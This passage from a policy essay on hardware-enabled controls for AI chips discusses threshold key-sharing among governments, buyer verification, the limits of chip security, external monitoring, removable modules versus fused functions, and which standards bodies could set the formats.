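Sharing the keys also protects against theft. Suppose each member has a 10% chance of losing its key to a thief during the chips' lifetime, independently of the others. The chance that thieves get at least three of the five keys is:

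10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

If each member has a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign an update, the same sum gives the chance that the update fails.

| Signatures needed | Chance that an update fails | Chance that thieves can sign one |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder's | 10% | 10% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 41% | 0.001% |

Real governments are less independent than this. Allies may boycott a vote together, and if all five members kept their keys in the same kind of device, one flaw in that device could expose all the keys.

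A hostile member could also take the subtler route of signing two conflicting sets of rules. Any two groups of three out of five members share at least one member. Suppose China and India want to keep the old rules, while the United States, the EU and the smaller countries' representative sign a stricter update. If that representative also secretly joins China and India in extending the old rules, both versions have three valid signatures. Chips in China and India could then keep working under rules that the other members thought had ended. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests keeping each member's key in a device that numbers its signatures and will not produce two that conflict, but leaves the details to further research.

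Majority voting also has a political problem. Three members could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by the fourth, perhaps to force that member to share its technology. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore predicts that major powers will insist on a veto, and its basic plan requires every keyholder to sign a new rule. The rules would then be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant member would accept.

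A veto would be more dangerous if the rules expired. The plan gives each version a limited life, for example three months, after which chips lock unless their owners have installed a newer one. This stops owners from ignoring updates, but a country that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign any new version and wait for everyone else's chips to lock. The plan would therefore let a majority extend the existing rules. With five members, a change would need all five signatures and an extension only three, so one hostile member could block changes to the rules but couldn't make the chips lock.

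Freezing the rules could still do harm, because the updates that change them also repair security flaws. One member could leave a known flaw open in every chip by withholding its signature. The plan also discusses a permanent set of basic permissions, which it compares to a bill of rights. Small computations would always be allowed, so a hospital could keep running a small model while governments argued. These permissions would be hard to build into early versions, and nobody could repair a flaw in the permanent part without the owners' cooperation.

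Some countries would have no key at all. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement among the states that produce the latest chips. Members could require security features in all such chips, and several parties might have to sign before a developer could begin the largest training runs. The agreement might reassure its members, but a buyer in Malaysia would be relying on several foreign governments instead of one. A shared key for smaller states, as in the example, would give Malaysia some influence over the rules.

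### What could a buyer check?

Even if the keys are shared, a buyer still doesn't know what is inside the chip. Publishing the design would help, especially if the buyer fears that a foreign government could use the tamper response that disables a FlexHEG as a remote kill switch. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the tamper-response circuits entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely, and publishing the whole design so that others could confirm this.

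The buyer then has to check whether the chip it received matches the published design. A laboratory can strip a chip layer by layer and scan each layer with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample, and its size depends on how many chips the buyer fears were altered. If the maker put a backdoor in every chip, inspectors need only one chip, though the backdoor may be hard to find. If someone altered one chip in a hundred, inspectors would need to destroy about 230, the same sample as for missing chips. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $6.9 million. A government or a group of buyers sharing the cost could afford that, but few companies would do it alone.

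Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by scanning only certain parts of the chip, such as its security circuits. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the rest of the chip uses those circuits, because a maker could include a well-designed open-source circuit as a decoy.

Software is easier to inspect, especially if it is open source, like Fleet Intelligence's agent. But customers can't learn from the agent's code what Nvidia does with the data afterwards, or what the firmware inside the chip is doing. They may also fear a secret update meant for them alone. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves that somebody approved an update, but that proving nobody approved a different one would probably require evidence from every device that contains the signing key.

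Some of these doubts would matter less if the control could report very little. If each of 100,000 chips could send only one yes or no a day, a spy who controlled all the answers would need nearly 180,000 years to extract an 810-gigabyte model such as Llama 3.1 405B. The owner could enforce the limit by controlling the connection, without trusting the device. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a related approach with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using hardware protections that let the institute test an AI model while keeping both sides' information confidential.

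Even a single answer can be sensitive, such as whether a chip is at a military base, so the owner also needs to know what the inspector is asking. But Baker and colleagues note that an owner who sees the tests in advance may find ways to cheat.

### Why the chip itself is hard to trust

Openness and limited reporting protect the buyer from the control. The government that relies on the control worries instead that the chip's owner will defeat it. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, thought the security features in current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust enough to verify agreements between states. They list six problems.

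| Problem | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Researchers have defeated the protections of some secure processors, though some products have improved. |
| Poor security practices | Chipmakers rarely ask leading outside experts to attack their designs, and the main AI chips lack a region reserved for security. |
| Performance comes first | Security can slow a chip down or delay its release, and customers pay for speed. |
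| Untrusted suppliers | A rival state may suspect the designer or manufacturer of hiding something in the chip. |
| Untrusted surroundings | The owner controls the building and the network, and so has every chance to tamper. |
| Difficult repairs | Makers can fix some firmware after sale, but usually not the circuits. |

The last problem could be expensive. Replacing four million H100s, about as many data-centre chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

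These problems do not all affect location checks equally. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies the chip's secret key as the main thing to protect in a location check. Protecting that key is a smaller engineering task than securing a control that must monitor everything a chip computes.

Ansari argues that a control doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as an inspector can tell if someone has interfered with the device. Nuclear inspectors rely on the same principle, known as tamper evidence. This standard suits countries that admit inspectors and care about getting caught. It is less useful against a smuggling ring, because inspectors have to find a chip before they can check it for tampering.

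### Measuring from outside

Baker and colleagues would do part of the checking with separate devices outside the chip. Some would record a random sample of the data that chips send one another, and others would measure physical quantities such as power use and temperature. Inspectors would compare the readings with what the owner said the chips had been doing, as in the power experiments on Nvidia's H200.

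A separate device can be much simpler than an AI chip, and its designers don't have to compete on speed. Rival states could jointly design one, publish the plans, watch the factory and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. The owner could also keep the devices off the internet, so nobody abroad could use them to spy or shut down the data centre.

Inspectors would also need somewhere to test the owner's account. Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster" of computers. The inspectors would supply and run the machines, while the country under inspection would control the room, search people as they left and limit the data that went out. This way, neither side would have to trust the other's computers. Inspectors could rerun random portions of a training run there and check whether the results roughly matched what the developer had declared.

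These methods also have drawbacks. Precise results might require a sensor for every AI chip, which could mean making and installing millions. Using one sensor for each rack of 72 chips would reduce the number for four million chips to about 56,000, but would make a small amount of hidden work harder to notice. Recording the chips' traffic is useful only if inspectors can read it, so the owner would have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share a key. That raises the same dispute the banks had with the designers of TLS 1.3. The most thorough recorders would also require changes to the hardware around the chips, some of which comes packaged with them.

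Baker and colleagues would add three methods that depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. This brings their count to six largely independent layers of checks, including the chip's own features. They expect that it will be possible to evade the technical layers until researchers make much more progress. The human methods are closer to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work if a government pressed its engineers to lie.

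### A removable module or a fused function?

*Tussle in Cyberspace* (Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues, 2002) advised internet engineers to separate any function that people are likely to fight over from the rest of a design, even if there is no technical reason to and the result is less efficient. David Clark, who had also helped write the end-to-end argument, and his colleagues used "tussle" for the continuing struggle among users, companies and governments to turn the internet to their own purposes.

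"Tussle in Cyberspace" uses domain names as an example of a failure to keep separate disputes apart. The names identify machines, but companies also treat them as trademarks, so legal disputes over brands disrupt the system for finding computers. If the designers had separated the two uses, people could have fought over trademarks without affecting anything else. The Internet Governance Project commented that "tussle" is only a new word for what political economists have long called distributional conflict, but valued the attempt to connect such conflict with decisions about network design.

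The advice applies to AI chips because a single firmware update can both repair a flaw that thieves could use and add a location check or a licence. An owner who distrusts the new control may put off the whole update and leave the flaw open. Attestation has a similar problem. Customers of cloud companies use it to confirm that their data is safe, but some owners may try to avoid it if it also becomes a tool of export control.

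A module beside the chip would keep the disputed function separate from the chip itself. Petrie and Aarne think the computer's network card is the most promising place for outside engineers to build one. A buyer could inspect the card without destroying a $30,000 chip. If the card had an unfixable flaw, the owner could replace it and keep the chip. At an assumed $1,000 each, four million new cards would cost $4 billion, a thirtieth of the cost of replacing the chips. The seller could also leave the card out where no rule required it, so American hospitals would not have to run a control meant for exports.

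The owner could also remove the card. This may be acceptable for verification, because a missing card can't respond to a landmark server and officials could ask why. But a removable card is a poor way to enforce a licence, since the chip would work without it unless the maker also built a lock into the chip. A network card can also monitor less of the chip's activity. Petrie and Aarne expect a function deep inside the hardware to be considerably more secure and to get more reliable data.

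The choice therefore depends on what the control is for. A location check or a record of use could sit in a module, though less securely. A licence that has to stop a smuggled chip from working probably couldn't, and buyers fear that control most. Clark and colleagues concede that some interests are opposed and that no design will satisfy everyone.

They also recommend giving each party a choice, just as email users can choose which company's server handles their mail. A chip's owner might likewise choose among several approved auditors or landmark-server operators, including some outside the United States. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act takes a small step towards this by accepting several kinds of evidence, although Commerce would choose among them.

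### Who could write the standard?

Buyers could choose among auditors more easily if all chips responded to auditors' queries in the same format. Petrie and Aarne want standard interfaces so that one module could work with new kinds of AI chip. They estimate that designing an open-source guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years. Engineers could start from OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open designs that Ansari names for the part of a chip that anchors its security.

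Some general groundwork exists. In April 2025 the IETF published RFC 9711, the Entity Attestation Token, a standard format for the signed claims in an attestation. It includes an optional field for a device's position, but the device reports that position itself, so an export-control system would still need a landmark to check it.

The IETF is a natural place to continue this work, because it publishes its drafts and lets anyone criticise them. Its wiretapping policy would not obviously block a location standard, since a location check doesn't pass anyone's communications to a third party. A usage check that copied a customer's data to an inspector would be much closer to wiretapping. Many participants might object to either check, because both guard against the owner of the equipment. The IETF also has no power to make anyone adopt a standard or to decide which government should hold a key.

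Governments have formal authority at the ITU-T, and Malaysia, China and the United States are all members, so a standard agreed there might look less like an American rule. But a single government can block a draft, and outsiders can't read the working papers, which is a serious drawback because buyers need to inspect the control. The New IP dispute also suggests that delegates would judge a proposal partly by who brought it. China would have reason to distrust an American standard for tracking chips, just as American officials distrusted Huawei's protocol.

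A sponsor that loses at one standards body can try another. The banks got their version of TLS from ETSI after the IETF turned them down, and Huawei took IPv6+ to ETSI after New IP failed. Chip controls could also end up with competing standards, but these would do less damage than competing internet protocols because an inspector could carry equipment for both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips.

The work could also be divided, with an open technical body defining the signed reply, the timing test and the ways to check a device, while governments negotiated who holds the keys and what happens when a chip fails. Similarly, members of the proposed Secure Chips Agreement could convene technical experts to revise the chips' security functions. The division would never be complete because, as Clark and colleagues argue, no design is neutral. If the engineers included a field for a chip's exact coordinates,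 some government would probably ask for it to be filled in. A government that wanted more than a yes or no on whether the chip was in a permitted country would have to reopen the standard if the format allowed only that answer.
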